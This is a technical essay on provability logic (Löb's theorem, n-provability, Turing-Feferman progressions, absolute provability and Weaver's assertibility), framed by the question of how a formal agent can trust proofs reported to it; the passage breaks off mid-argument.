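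Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to Con(PA), passes this test, and so does its negation. PA + Con(PA) is consistent because all its axioms hold of the ordinary numbers, and PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. Rosser showed how to construct such a sentence for any consistent theory T that contains PA, even if T's axioms don't all hold of the ordinary numbers. *Turing jumps through provability* (Joosten, 2015) gives the proof. Let R be equivalent to "R has a refutation, and no proof of R has a smaller code". If T proved R, it could check that no refutation comes before that proof, and so it would refute R as well. If T refuted R, it could check that no proof comes before that refutation, and so it would prove R as well. A consistent T therefore neither proves nor refutes R, so T + R and T + ¬R are both consistent.

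An agent could not reason with such a notion. Modus ponens fails, because R and R → ⊥ both pass the test but ⊥ does not. The agent also could not prove that any sentence passes, even 0 = 0. An inconsistent theory refutes every sentence, so ¬□¬A implies Con(T) for every A, and T does not prove Con(T).

Requiring the theory to be true excludes one member of each such pair. If a true theory proves A, then A is true, because logic preserves truth. If A is true, then PA + A is a true theory that proves it. "Some true theory proves A" therefore just means that A is true. Wright (1994), in *About "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem"*, calls it very natural to suppose that either the Gödel sentence of a consistent system or its negation must be true. He adds that Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected this, along with the deeper idea that arithmetic describes a subject matter. On Wittgenstein's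 view, it is unclear what a true theory would be.

Those who accept arithmetical truth face a different obstacle, Tarski's theorem. Löb's theorem shows that T cannot prove W(A) ↔ A for every A, whatever formula W is. Tarski's theorem also rules out a W for which these equivalences are all true, even if T cannot prove them. Suppose that W holds of exactly the codes of true sentences. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ ¬W(L), and this equivalence is true because PA's theorems are true. L is then true exactly when W(L) is false, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore no formula of arithmetic can express "some true theory proves A". A designer could add a truth predicate for arithmetical sentences as a new symbol, but it would not apply to sentences that contain it.

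### True axioms of limited complexity

The partial definitions of truth behind Feferman's predicate each cover sentences up to a fixed complexity. They suggest a restriction that arithmetic can express. A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes some finite check. Con(PA) is one, and so is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that the pair passes a check", such as the claim that a program halts on every input. Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" raises the index by one. Σₙ sentences are built the same way but begin with "there is", so □A is Σ₁.

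Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, defines n-provability with a formula that amounts to this:

[n]A means: there is a true Πₙ sentence B such that T proves B → A.

This is a version of "some theory proves A" in which the theories allowed are T + B, for true B of the stated complexity. One B is enough, because a proof that uses several such sentences can use their conjunction. [0]A is equivalent to □A, but 1-provability already covers much more than T proves. Con(PA) is 1-provable, and so is Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, since each can serve as its own B. Checking a proof is not enough to confirm [1]A, because one would also need to know that B is true. Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018), in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability*, note that for n above 0 no program can in general list all the n-provable sentences.

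The derivability conditions hold for [n] as they do for □. D1 is immediate, since a theorem of T is provable without B. For D2, if B yields A → C and B′ yields A, then B and B′ together yield C. D3 follows from the more general fact that T proves S → [n]S for every Σₙ₊₁ sentence S. S states that some number has a Πₙ property. If S is true, then "x has the property" is a true Πₙ sentence for some particular x, so it can serve as B, and S follows from it. Since [n]A is a Σₙ₊₁ sentence, [n]A → [n][n]A is a special case.

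Löb's theorem therefore applies to [n] too, so T proves [n]A → A only if T proves A. According to Joosten, the axioms of the logic GL also hold for a close variant of [n]. Letting the agent use true axioms doesn't help it trust its own notion of proof, because [n] also covers proofs that use those axioms.

But each level can establish the soundness of the level below. For every sentence A, T proves

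[n+1]([n]A → A).

Kolmakov and Beklemishev prove this by cases inside T. If [n]A holds, then so does [n+1]A, and [n]A → A is (n+1)-provable because it follows from A. If [n]A fails, then ¬[n]A is a true Πₙ₊₁ sentence, so it can be used as an axiom at level n + 1, and it implies [n]A → A. For n = 0, PA proves every instance of its own soundness schema to be 1-provable.

This suggests a better rule for the spaceship agent than accepting □A in place of A. The agent may act on A whenever it has proved [n]A for some n. In the example Weaver credits to Freer, the agent has proved A ∨ □A but neither disjunct. By D1, it can prove [1](A ∨ □A). It can also prove [1](□A → A), so by D2 it can prove [1]A, and it may build the ship. The rule also handles Weaver's other difficult case, in which every A(n) is provable but their generalisation is Con(PA). Con(PA) is the soundness instance for ⊥, so PA proves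 [1]Con(PA).

Mingzhong Cai showed that the sentences that T proves to be n-provable for some n are exactly the theorems of T plus uniform soundness for T. Kolmakov and Beklemishev give a short proof of this result. So the designer could get the same actions by adding uniform soundness to the agent's axioms and keeping the strict licence. Using n-provability may still be worthwhile, because it can make proofs much shorter. Kolmakov and Beklemishev show this for a weak theory of arithmetic, where the difference in length is more than exponential. Either way, the agent gains one layer of trust, which is justified if PA proves only true sentences, though PA cannot prove that the new layer is sound.

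### The theory as a variable

A report that a sentence is provable in "some theory" omits which theory the proof used, the information the receiving agent most needs. A two-place predicate, "t proves A", includes it. Here t describes a theory, and it can be the code of a finite list of axioms or, when there are infinitely many, a formula that identifies them. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* constructs the predicate uniformly from any such formula. Beklemishev (2013), in *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles*, likewise works with descriptions of theories rather than theories as sets of sentences.

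For each theory t, the agent needs to know whether its own theory proves "if t proves A, then A". If the agent reasons in PA, and PA proves that t includes all of PA, the answer is the same as when t is PA. Any proof of A in PA would also be a proof in t, so the conditional would imply □A → A, which by Löb's theorem PA proves only when it proves A. Strengthening t therefore does not make its proofs more useful to the agent.

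If t is a finitely axiomatised part of PA, the answer is yes, as with the program that certified which axioms it used. PA also proves each such part consistent, and the levels of n-provability help show how. Elementary arithmetic (EA) is a weak theory that has exponentiation but allows induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers. IΣₙ is PA with induction restricted to Σₙ formulas. EA is n-consistent if no contradiction follows from EA together with all true Πₙ sentences. According to Kolmakov and Beklemishev, Leivant and Ono showed that IΣₙ has the same theorems as EA plus the statement that EA is (n+1)-consistent.

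1. PA contains IΣₙ₊₁, so it proves that EA is (n+2)-consistent.
2. PA also proves that EA is (n+1)-consistent. This statement is a Πₙ₊₂ sentence.
3. By line 1, EA remains consistent when any true Πₙ₊₂ sentence is added to it. By line 2, the statement that EA is (n+1)-consistent is such a sentence.
4. EA plus that statement is IΣₙ, so IΣₙ is consistent.

Any finite batch of PA's axioms is contained in some IΣₙ, so the argument covers every batch, one at a time.

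The argument only needs IΣₙ₊₁, so an agent that reasons in IΣₙ₊₁ can accept a report that IΣₙ proves a ship's controller never reaches a failing state. As before, consistency is enough for claims of this form. A designer might extend the idea to a chain of agents, each with a weaker theory than its builder, but the theories IΣₙ run out after finitely many steps down. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that some sequences of consistent theories become weaker forever. Here one theory is stronger than another if its consistency implies the other's but not conversely. All known examples of such sequences use self-reference and other devices made for the purpose. For some pairs of theories, neither theory's consistency implies the other's, so agents with different theories may be unable to settle whose is stronger.

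Trusting several theories also requires care, because T + R and T + ¬R contradict each other even though each is consistent if T is. Beklemishev devised a calculus for such questions, in which letters stand for theories and operations combine theories or turn a theory into a statement of its soundness. The calculus derives uniform soundness for each of two theories from uniform soundness for the two combined, but not the converse. It includes every general principle of this kind that PA can prove, and a program can decide in polynomial time whether it includes a given principle. An agent could therefore settle such questions quickly if it already has a theory to start from.

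### Adding trust step by step

Someone who accepts a theory has good reason to accept its consistency sentence too, and can add that sentence as an axiom. Alan Turing studied in his doctoral thesis what happens if this step is repeated without end:

```
T_0     = PA
T_(n+1) = T_n + Con(T_n)
T_ω     = T_0, T_1, T_2, ... taken together
T_(ω+1) = T_ω + Con(T_ω)
```

The label ω marks the first stage after all the finite ones. After it come ω + 1, ω + 2, later 2ω and so on. Logicians call these labels ordinals, and their essential property is that no infinite sequence of stages descends from any of them. Each finite stage is strictly stronger than the one before, by Gödel's second theorem.

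But as Walsh points out, these lines do not determine T_(ω+1). Con(T_ω), like Feferman's consistency statement, depends on how the axioms are described, and T_ω has many possible descriptions. There is no such choice at the finite stages, since each adds one sentence to a theory that already has a description.

Turing showed how much depends on this choice. For any true Π₁ sentence F, some way of describing the stages makes T_(ω+1) prove F. A simplified version of his trick uses this description:

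a is an axiom if it is an axiom of T_ω, or if some number below a is a counterexample to F.

Since F is true, it has no counterexamples, and the description picks out exactly the axioms of T_ω. If F had a counterexample c, every sentence with a code above c would be an axiom, including contradictions. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the theory with this description is consistent, then F holds. Adding the consistency sentence therefore yields F. The proof doesn't use the earlier consistency sentences, and an agent has no reason to accept the new one unless it already knows F. Turing wrote that the theorem was "of no value" because a proof of Fermat's last theorem obtained this way would assume Fermat's last theorem. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) notes that no single description works for all true Π₁ sentences, because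 it would produce a consistent theory with listable axioms that proved them all, which is impossible.

Turing conjectured that adding the soundness schema at each step, instead of the consistency sentence, would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962 but showed that it holds for uniform soundness. Pakhomov and colleagues give a short proof of this positive result. For any sentence F of arithmetic, they construct a computable ordering of stages that has no infinite descending sequence exactly when F is true. Adding uniform soundness along this ordering, and once more at the end, proves induction along the ordering, which implies F. They also show that an ordering of type ω + 1 is enough for any true Π₃ sentence, so if there are infinitely many twin primes, some such ordering leads to a proof. True sentences of higher complexity need longer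 orderings.

By Feferman's theorem, an agent that repeatedly adds the soundness of what it already trusts can prove each truth of arithmetic at some stage. But the agent has reason to accept a stage only if it knows that no infinite sequence descends from that stage, and for the orderings in the proof, this amounts to knowing F. Some single paths through the possible stages even allow uniform soundness to prove all arithmetical truths, but Walsh notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

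When everyone agrees in advance on a natural description, the number of steps does carry information. Kolmakov and Beklemishev show that the sentences PA proves to be 1-provable are exactly those that follow from PA when the soundness schema is added ε₀ times. The ordinal ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen had derived PA's consistency from the assumption that no infinite sequence descends from ε₀. An agent that accepts ε₀ as a safe point to stop therefore relies on an assumption that PA cannot prove, since PA would otherwise prove its own consistency.

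Feferman proposed that the agent should advance to a stage only after an earlier theory in the sequence has proved the stage legitimate. *Remarks on the content and extension of the notion of provability* (Horsten 2005) explains the result. PA proves many stages legitimate, the theories at those stages prove more, and so on. This removes the hidden assumptions, but all the theories the agent can reach this way together form part of one axiomatic theory, called predicative analysis, and a program can list their theorems. The combined theory cannot prove its own soundness. Trusting everything the procedure can reach would therefore be a further extension, which no theory reached by the procedure justifies.

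Horsten also raises a more practical objection. An agent that adopts axioms one at a time never finishes the finite stages, so it is unclear how it would reach ω. He is reluctant to rule out the idealisation, and mentions that some models of general relativity allow infinitely many computations in a finite time.

### What an agent is able to prove

Another way to restrict "some theory" is to require that the agent know the theory's axioms. Horsten examines this reading for an idealised human reasoner he calls Peter. A proof here is any demonstration that does not depend on observation, and an axiom is a one-line proof. The argument that Gödel's predicate captures what Peter can prove runs as follows.

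1. Peter is able to prove A exactly when he knows axioms and rules from which A follows in finitely many steps.
2. A program could therefore list everything that Peter is able to prove.
3. By a result of William Craig's, any set of sentences that a program can list has a computable set of axioms. So there is a formal theory S that proves exactly what Peter is able to prove.
4. So "Peter is able to prove A" means the same as "S proves A".
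5. If S is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem Peter cannot prove that he is unable to prove 0 = 1.

Gödel rejected line 1. He held that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". On this view, Peter can prove whatever follows from axioms he will eventually accept, perhaps by reflecting on those he has now. This casts doubt on line 2. A program might still be able to list everything Peter can prove if he acquires new axioms systematically, in a single sequence with at most ω stages, but nothing guarantees this if he acquires them unsystematically. Horsten adopts Gödel's reading. He also considers a looser one, on which Peter can prove whatever he might have proved in other circumstances, but finds it too vague because nobody knows how far human abilities could extend. In another paper, Horsten formalises a version of this looser reading, analysing "provable" as "possibly,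 some mathematician has a proof".

Hao Wang objects to line 4, and his objection applies even if the first three lines are correct. Peter seems able to prove that he cannot prove 0 = 1. Whatever he proves is true, since otherwise he would not have proved it, and 0 = 1 is not true. The logician William Reinhardt similarly remarked that we call something knowledge only if it is true. Horsten finds that this reasoning does not conflict with Tarski's theorem, since it uses the principle "if A is true, then A" only for the sentence 0 = 1. He concludes that the provability predicate of S does not express what Peter means by "able to prove".

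The objection is right about Peter's concept, but it gives him no reason to trust S. As with Rosser's and Feferman's predicates, two expressions apply to the same sentences without being provably equivalent. Peter gets his consistency proof because he counts a sentence as an axiom only if it is true, but this means he can no longer tell by inspection whether a sentence he uses as an axiom really is one. Horsten suggests that we may be in the same situation. Peter might know a program that lists every sentence he uses as an axiom, yet be unable to know that all of them are true.

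A formal agent starts from that position, because its designer has written its theory down. It could adopt the word "proof" in Peter's sense and would then know, by definition, that whatever it has proved is true. But when its assistant reports a derivation in T, the agent would have to show that the derivation is a proof in this stricter sense, which requires the soundness of T. A different proposal takes Peter's notion as basic, without naming a theory. Logicians call this notion absolute provability.

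Horsten ends with a dilemma about how new axioms arise. If the process is irregular, we can say nothing informative about how far provability extends. If it is systematic, every known procedure yields a set of theorems that a program can list. A formal agent without outside help must adopt axioms systematically, because its way of adopting them is part of its program. By running that program, we could list every sentence the agent will ever accept. If those sentences form a consistent theory that contains PA, Löb's theorem applies to that theory. New axioms from its designers could let the agent prove more, but it would be relying on the designers' judgement that those axioms are sound.

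## Provability with no theory named

Horsten's reasoner Peter counts an argument as a proof only if it establishes a truth. Absolute provability takes this notion of proof as basic, so a sentence is provable if some correct reasoning establishes it, whatever axioms that reasoning uses. An agent that could use this notion could go from "there is a proof that the ship is safe" to "the ship is safe", because the second follows from the first by the meaning of "proof". Gödel proposed absolute provability before Löb proved his theorem.

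### Gödel's axioms of 1933

In a short note of 1933, Gödel showed how to read intuitionistic logic in classical terms. Intuitionists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if we have a proof of it. Makarenko (2019), in *Intuitionistic Logic versus Classical Logic*, sets out the system Gödel used. It adds to classical logic an operator B, for *beweisbar* ("provable"), with three axioms and a rule:

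- BA → A.
- B(A → C) → (BA → BC).
- BA → BBA.
- If A is a theorem, then so is BA.

Gödel's translation puts B in front of the parts of a formula, so that the ordinary truth tables apply to whether the parts are provable instead of whether they are true. For example, "A or not A", which intuitionists do not accept in general, becomes BA ∨ B¬BA: either A is provable, or it is provable that A is not provable. Gödel's axioms do not yield this for every A. He claimed that they yield the translation of every intuitionistic theorem, and he conjectured that they yield the translation of no other formula. J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski proved the conjecture in 1948. If we read B as "necessarily", the system is S4, one of C. I. Lewis's modal logics.

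The second and third axioms and the rule correspond to D2, D3 and D1. The system adds BA → A, the whole soundness schema. The rule applies to this axiom too, so the system yields B(BA → A), and B therefore cannot mean provability in a fixed theory. Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, takes the case where the theory is PA and A is ⊥. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Gödel knew this, and *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) quotes his remedy, which was to understand provability "in the absolute sense", so that a claim is provable if one can make it evident. Saitou and Noguchi note that the standard provability predicate obeys GL, not S4. GL has Löb's principle where S4 has BA → A, and a logic with both proves every sentence.

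### The paradox

S4 is consistent, but its formulas have no means of referring to themselves. Ordinary language and arithmetic do. The philosopher Graham Priest, in an essay in Inference (2021), describes the paradox that results. It has three premises:

1. Whatever is provable is true.
2. Whatever has been proved is provable.
3. Some sentence G is equivalent to "G is not provable".

Suppose G is provable. Then G is true by premise 1, so by premise 3 it is not provable. This is a contradiction, so G is not provable. By premise 3, G's unprovability is equivalent to G, so we have proved G. Then G is provable by premise 2, which contradicts what we showed above.

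The argument follows the same steps as Montague's theorem, but that theorem shows only that a consistent theory cannot prove all instances of its soundness schema, which may still all be true. It is harder to say that the schema is true but unprovable when the provability is absolute. As Priest observes, "prove" means something like "establish", so premise 1 seems true by definition, and whatever is true by definition should be easy to prove.

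Banning sentences that mention themselves would not help. *Proving Unprovability* (Whittle, 2017) uses a pair of sentences: D is "E is not provable", and E is "D is provable". If E is provable, it is true, so D is provable and therefore true, so E is not provable. This proves D. So D is provable, which proves E and contradicts D. It also does not help if the agent merely believes premise 1. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander, 2012) cites a 1980 theorem by Thomason about agents whose beliefs include all logical truths and satisfy D2 and D3. If such an agent can reason about arithmetic and believes, for each sentence A, that A is true if it believes A, then it believes every sentence.

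One way to respond to the argument is to deny that "provable" has the same meaning throughout. Another, which Stewart Shapiro's work makes possible, is to use a language in which G cannot be formed. Alexander restricts premise 2, and Whittle builds theories that do not prove premise 1 in general. Priest keeps all three premises and faults the logic that connects them.

### Numbering the uses of "provable"

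A letter to Inference in reply to Priest considers adding subscripts to the word "provable". "It is not provable that all provable sentences are true" sounds absurd, but "it is not provable₁ that all provable₂ sentences are true" does not. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* describes an exact version, using a series of theories in which each T_(n+1) contains T_n and the soundness schema for T_n. If B_nA means that T_n proves A, the troublesome formula B(BA → A) becomes B_(n+1)(B_nA → A), which holds by construction. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) proves that S4 is exactly the logic of hierarchies in which every theory is sound and the theory above it proves its soundness.

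The numbers remove the paradox. Let G be equivalent to ¬B_nG. T_(n+1) proves B_nG → G, so it proves G, and B_(n+1)G is true. This is consistent with G, which only rules out a proof of G in T_n. The numbers also allow a claim that S4 excludes. In S4, B(A ∧ ¬BA) is contradictory, so no statement can be proved to be both true and unprovable. But B_1(A ∧ ¬B_0A) can hold. For example, if T_0 is PA and A is Con(PA), then T_1 proves both A and that PA does not prove A.

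An agent that reasons in T_(n+1) can trust proofs in T_n but not proofs at its own level, as with any added layer of soundness. It also cannot adopt the policy "whatever any level proves is true", because "provable at some level" is a new notion of provability that would need its own number.

The letter attributes a similar complaint to Priest, although his essay does not discuss numbering. According to this complaint, the ordinary word "provable" has no index, and Gödel seems to use the ordinary word when he shows that some true sentence is unprovable. Numbering would therefore start an infinite regress and leave his proof unexplained. The point about Gödel's proof is weak, because PA proves "if T is consistent, then T's Gödel sentence is true" using only □. The point about the ordinary word is stronger, because someone who accepts every level for the same reason accepts more than any single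 level can prove, and the numbered language cannot express this.

### Keeping G out of the language

The diagonal lemma needs a formula C(x) into which we can insert the code of a sentence. An operator attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, so it has no place for a code. Shapiro's epistemic arithmetic, whose language Alexander describes, adds such an operator, B, to PA, along with the S4 principles and induction for formulas that contain B. The system is consistent, because its axioms all hold if we read BA as A.

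An agent that reasons in this system can prove BA → A for every A, and can prove ¬B⊥. But the system proves no sentence of ordinary arithmetic that PA does not. If we delete every B from a derivation in the system, what remains is essentially a derivation in PA, because BA → A turns into A → A and the other S4 principles become equally trivial. So if the safety of the spaceship can be stated in ordinary arithmetic, the agent may build only the ships it could have built before.

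The agent also loses the ability to generalise over sentences. It can state that A(n) is provable for every number n, but not that everything its assistant proves is true, or that there is a sentence it cannot prove itself. The assistant's report, □A, is a claim about codes, so the agent needs □A → BA to use it. If □ refers to a weaker theory, a designer can add this implication as one more layer of trust. But if □ refers to the agent's own theory, □A → BA and BA → A give □A → A, and Löb's theorem applies again.

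Whittle gets a similar result with a predicate. Each sentence has a name in quotation marks, and apart from the vocabulary for negation and "if–then", nothing in the language can distinguish one sentence from another. Under this restriction, a theory can satisfy D1 to D3 and prove its own consistency without giving up any arithmetic. But the theory cannot use code numbers in place of its sentences, so an agent using the theory could not describe a proof checker that works on those sentences.

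Self-reference returns if the agent learns its own program, a result Alexander takes from work by T. J. Carlson. Here B means "the agent knows". Suppose the agent knows that a certain program e lists exactly those numbers x for which it knows "program x never lists x". If e lists e, then the agent knows that e never lists e, and since knowledge is true, e never lists e. This is a contradiction, so e never lists e. But the agent can follow this reasoning too, so it knows that e never lists e, which means that e does list e, again a contradiction. Carlson showed that a machine can consistently know that it is truthful and that some program describes what it knows, provided that it does not know which program.

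### Truths that do not count as proved

The last argument requires the agent to use the principle "what I know is true" in its own reasoning. Alexander prevents this by dividing the axioms into global ones, which the agent fully trusts, and local ones, which are true but which the agent may not know. The rule that infers BA from A applies only if the derivation of A uses no local axiom. If BA → A is local and the other principles are global, the system is consistent with PA even when B is a predicate. Alexander proves this by reading BA as "A follows from the part of the system without BA → A". Everything in that part is true under this reading, so BA → A is true too.

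The system still proves G, but the proof uses a local axiom, so BG does not follow. G is then a truth that the agent does not know. John Myhill proposed in 1960 that the rule should apply only to arithmetical sentences. Alexander objects that the rule should depend on how a sentence was derived, not on its form. Suppose an arithmetician knows only what PA proves, and A is a true arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove. If we describe this arithmetician using A and ¬BA as axioms, Myhill's rule lets us infer BA from A, which contradicts ¬BA. Alexander's rule does not allow that inference, because A is a local axiom.

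The same device lets a machine know its own code. For each n, Alexander defines a system with the global axiom that program n lists what the machine knows. A computer can turn n into a program that lists what follows from this system without BA → A. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an n for which this program lists the same things as program n. The machine with this n knows its code, and everything it knows is true, but it cannot also know that everything it knows is true.

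It is unclear whether the agent or only its designer is meant to reason with the local axioms. If the agent does, it proves sentences that B does not cover, so B is not its own notion of proof. If only the designer does, the agent gains no trust in itself. Alexander defends the arrangement with the distinction between objective and subjective knowledge of mathematics from Gödel's 1951 Gibbs lecture. A mathematician might become convinced, perhaps on empirical grounds, that mathematics is sound without being able to prove it. This is a plausible account of human trust, but a formal agent may act only on proofs.

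Ahrenbach instead removes D3 (BA → BBA), so that an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. He keeps the rule from A to BA and the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. He also adds axioms under which the agent's beliefs are consistent and it believes A only if it does not also believe that it fails to know A. Löb's proof no longer works, because it uses D3, but the paradox does not need D3. Ahrenbach keeps premises 1 and 2, and he insists that realistic agents can form self-referential sentences, which supplies premise 3. His logic of knowledge therefore becomes inconsistent once G is added. The inconsistency does not appear in his safety proof because the models he uses contain no self-referential sentences.

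The change works better for belief, where premise 1 is absent. An agent whose beliefs satisfy D1 and D2 but not D3 can consistently believe that its beliefs are consistent, just as PA proves the consistency statement for Feferman's predicate. But the agent can no longer assume that when it believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

### A predicate modelled on truth

A sentence that denies its own truth leads to a paradox much like the one about G, but Kripke and others have built languages that contain their own truth predicates by giving up some of the expected properties of truth. Whittle adapts this method to provability. He extends a given theory T to a theory U with a new predicate Pr, meant to express provability in U itself. U has a rule for inferring Pr(A) from A and another for inferring ¬Pr(A) from ¬A. It also has an axiom that whatever follows logically from finitely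 many provable sentences is provable.

U can prove its own consistency. It refutes ⊥, so it proves ¬Pr(⊥). This expresses consistency because ⊥ follows from any sentence and its negation, so if both were provable, ⊥ would be too. Whittle also shows that if T's theorems are true, then U's theorems are true when Pr is read as intended.

This approach loses D3, and with it any general proof of premise 1. U proves neither G nor ¬G, and neither Pr(G) nor ¬Pr(G). More generally, U proves ¬Pr(A) only when it refutes A. An agent that reasons in U therefore cannot show that a particular sentence is one it can neither prove nor refute.

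Unlike Rosser's and Feferman's predicates, Pr does not have consistency built into its definition. But the rule from ¬A to ¬Pr(A) is safe only if U is consistent, so an agent that adopts the rule has already accepted the consistency it goes on to prove. The proof therefore gives the agent no new grounds for believing that U is consistent. The rule does suit Whittle's aim of building a theory that represents everything its users believe, including that the theory is consistent.

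Pr is also too weakly connected to proofs that a computer can check. If T contains PA, then U also has Gödel's predicate for provability in U, and U cannot prove that ⊥ has no proof in that sense. So U cannot prove in general that a sentence with a coded proof in U satisfies Pr. When the agent's assistant reports that a coded proof of A exists, the agent may not even be able to conclude Pr(A).

Whittle's last theory does prove that G is unprovable, by weakening the logic. Let c be a name for the sentence ¬Pr(c), and let b be another name for the same sentence. The theory classifies this sentence as an exception. It proves b = c and ¬Pr(b), but it does not prove ¬Pr(c). The agent would have to accept that it cannot always replace a name with another name for the same thing.

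### Giving up modus ponens

Priest changes the logic more drastically. Löb's proof and Curry's paradox share the same steps, and he thinks it arbitrary to accept one and reject the other. He considers giving up either modus ponens or contraction, the rule that leads from A → (A → C) to A → C. He expects arithmetic without contraction to lose many standard results, so he prefers to give up modus ponens. In the paraconsistent logics he favours, a contradiction does not imply everything. Mathematicians usually understand A → C as ¬A ∨ C. If A and ¬A both hold, then ¬A ∨ C holds for any C, and modus ponens would allow us to derive C.

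Some arithmetics based on such a logic prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □A → A. They also prove both the Gödel sentence and its negation. Nobody knows whether they prove Henkin's sentence.

The letter objects that Priest rejects modus ponens but uses it to reach the conclusion of his proof by induction that these theories contain all arithmetical truths. It adds that "provable" no longer refers to the line-by-line reasoning that mathematicians call proof.

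A formal agent would be worse off, because it would have the whole soundness schema but could not use it. Deriving A from □A and □A → A requires modus ponens, which is not valid in these theories. A designer might allow the step wherever □A is not also false, but the agent could not tell when this holds, because the theories prove every arithmetical truth and so prove ¬(□A ∧ ¬□A) for every A, even when they also prove □A ∧ ¬□A. And since they prove some sentences along with their negations, a proof no longer guarantees truth, which was the reason for requiring proofs.

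### Whether the notion is definite

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the meaning of provability in a fixed theory as unproblematic, in contrast to notions such as necessity and knowledge. Absolute provability seems closer to knowledge. Gödel explained it as what one can make evident, but this doesn't specify to whom or after how much time. It also raises Horsten's question about which axioms people might accept in future.

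The S4 axioms do not settle what absolute provability means. They also hold when B means truth and in hierarchies of numbered theories, and, as Nogina recounts, they led to Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs, which names proofs explicitly. Most people who use the notion would say that Con(PA) is absolutely provable, since anyone who accepts PA can see that PA is consistent. But epistemic arithmetic proves neither B Con(PA) nor its negation, because deleting B from a proof of either would give a proof of Con(PA) or ¬Con(PA) in PA. The S4 axioms guarantee only that theorems are provable and falsehoods are not, whereas the equivalences between "A is true" and A determine exactly which arithmetical sentences are true, once the arithmetical facts are fixed.

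Even if the absolutely provable sentences of arithmetic form a definite set, no one can prove that a particular arithmetical formula F defines it. If someone could, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to the claim that it does not itself satisfy F, and the paradox would follow from premises 1 and 2. This does not show that the notion is indefinite, since even arithmetical truth cannot be defined by an arithmetical formula. But a defender cannot answer the doubt by giving a definition and proving it correct.

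The designer of a formal agent, by contrast, can derive such a formula from the agent's program. If B is to mean "provable by this agent" and the agent is to reason with the S4 axioms, the agent must never learn which program it is running.

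## Weaver's assertibility and other changes of logic

Nik Weaver gives up the implication BA → A, so his agent may know exactly which theory it reasons in. In *The Semantic Conception of Proof* (2011), Weaver takes a proof to be a text that compels rational acceptance of its conclusion. He treats the relation between proof and conclusion as primitive and does not tie it to a list of axioms. In later papers he calls a sentence assertible if it has a proof in this sense. Here JA means "A is assertible" (J for "justified"), and □ still stands for Gödel's predicate.

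A proof must be recognisable, which means that if p proves A, we must in principle be able to see that it does. Weaver then explains the logical words in terms of proofs. A proof of A ∨ B proves A or proves B. A proof of A → B is an argument that, once we grant A, compels us to accept B. ¬A is short for A → ⊥. When n ranges over the natural numbers, he arrives at these laws:

- A → JA, which he calls capture.
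- J(A → B) → (JA → JB).
- J(A ∧ B) ↔ (JA ∧ JB), and J(A ∨ B) ↔ (JA ∨ JB).
- ∃n JA(n) → J∃n A(n).
- ∀n JA(n) ↔ J∀n A(n).

The logic is intuitionistic, so A ∨ ¬A is not a general law. Weaver chooses this logic because the validity of one proof may depend on the validity of another that refers back to the first, and JA may then have no definite truth value. He keeps excluded middle for sentences of ordinary arithmetic, where this circularity cannot arise.

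One objection to capture is that a truth need not have a proof. Weaver defends capture through his reading of "if". He argues that whatever compels us to accept A is recognisable as a proof of A, so it also compels us to accept that A is assertible. In *A Formal System for Reasoning About Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) compares capture with the philosopher Michael Dummett's principle that any truth must be knowable in principle. Capture is still a strong assumption. Since A ∨ ¬A holds for every arithmetical A, capture gives JA ∨ J¬A, so every arithmetical question has an answer that some argument would compel us to accept.

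That is plausible only if proofs may be infinite. Weaver allows infinite proofs, and he also uses them to justify one half of the last law, the step from ∀n JA(n) to J∀n A(n), because an infinite proof can contain a separate proof for each number. He uses Fermat's last theorem to argue that a procedure for producing the separate proofs is not itself a proof of the general claim. Some assertible sentences may therefore have no proof that a machine could write down.

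### Why release is only a rule

Weaver accepts release, the step from JA to A, only as a rule of inference. You may infer A once you have proved JA, but he does not accept the implication JA → A.

If an agent has proved that the sentence "the ship will not blow up" is assertible, both the rule and the implication let it infer that the ship will not blow up. But the implication also applies to suppositions. With it, the agent could suppose J⊥, derive ⊥, and conclude ¬J⊥, which means that no correct reasoning ever leads to a contradiction. The rule does not allow this, because the agent has supposed J⊥ without proving it.

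Weaver's argument against the implication has five steps.

1. A proof of JA → A would have to compel us to accept A once we grant that A is assertible.
2. To grant that A is assertible is to grant that some p proves A.
3. To get from "p proves A" to A, we must rely on p being sound.
4. We know nothing else about p. If JA → A is a general law, p may use that law.
5. So the argument for the law relies on the soundness of proofs that use the law, which is circular.

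He compares the implication to an axiom stating that the theory containing it is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent. The same circularity explains why the law for "there is" holds in only one direction. From J∃n A(n) we know that some p proves a suitable n exists, but we would have to trust p to extract n.

The argument shows only that one way of justifying the implication fails, not that the implication is false or harmful. Willard's weak theories are consistent even though each has an axiom stating that the theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Weaver also concedes in 2025 that the rule is open to the same criticism if we adopt it without restriction, since it assumes that every compelling proof of JA supplies a proof of A, and he defends it only for particular settings. The better reason to reject the implication is that it produces a contradiction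 together with the other laws.

### A sentence that says its own negation is provable

Let L be a sentence for which L ↔ J¬L. In words, L says that its own negation is provable in Weaver's sense.

1. Suppose L. Then J¬L, because that is what L says, and JL by capture. Together these give J⊥. So L → J⊥.
2. Suppose ¬L. Then J¬L by capture, and this is equivalent to L, which contradicts ¬L. So ¬¬L.

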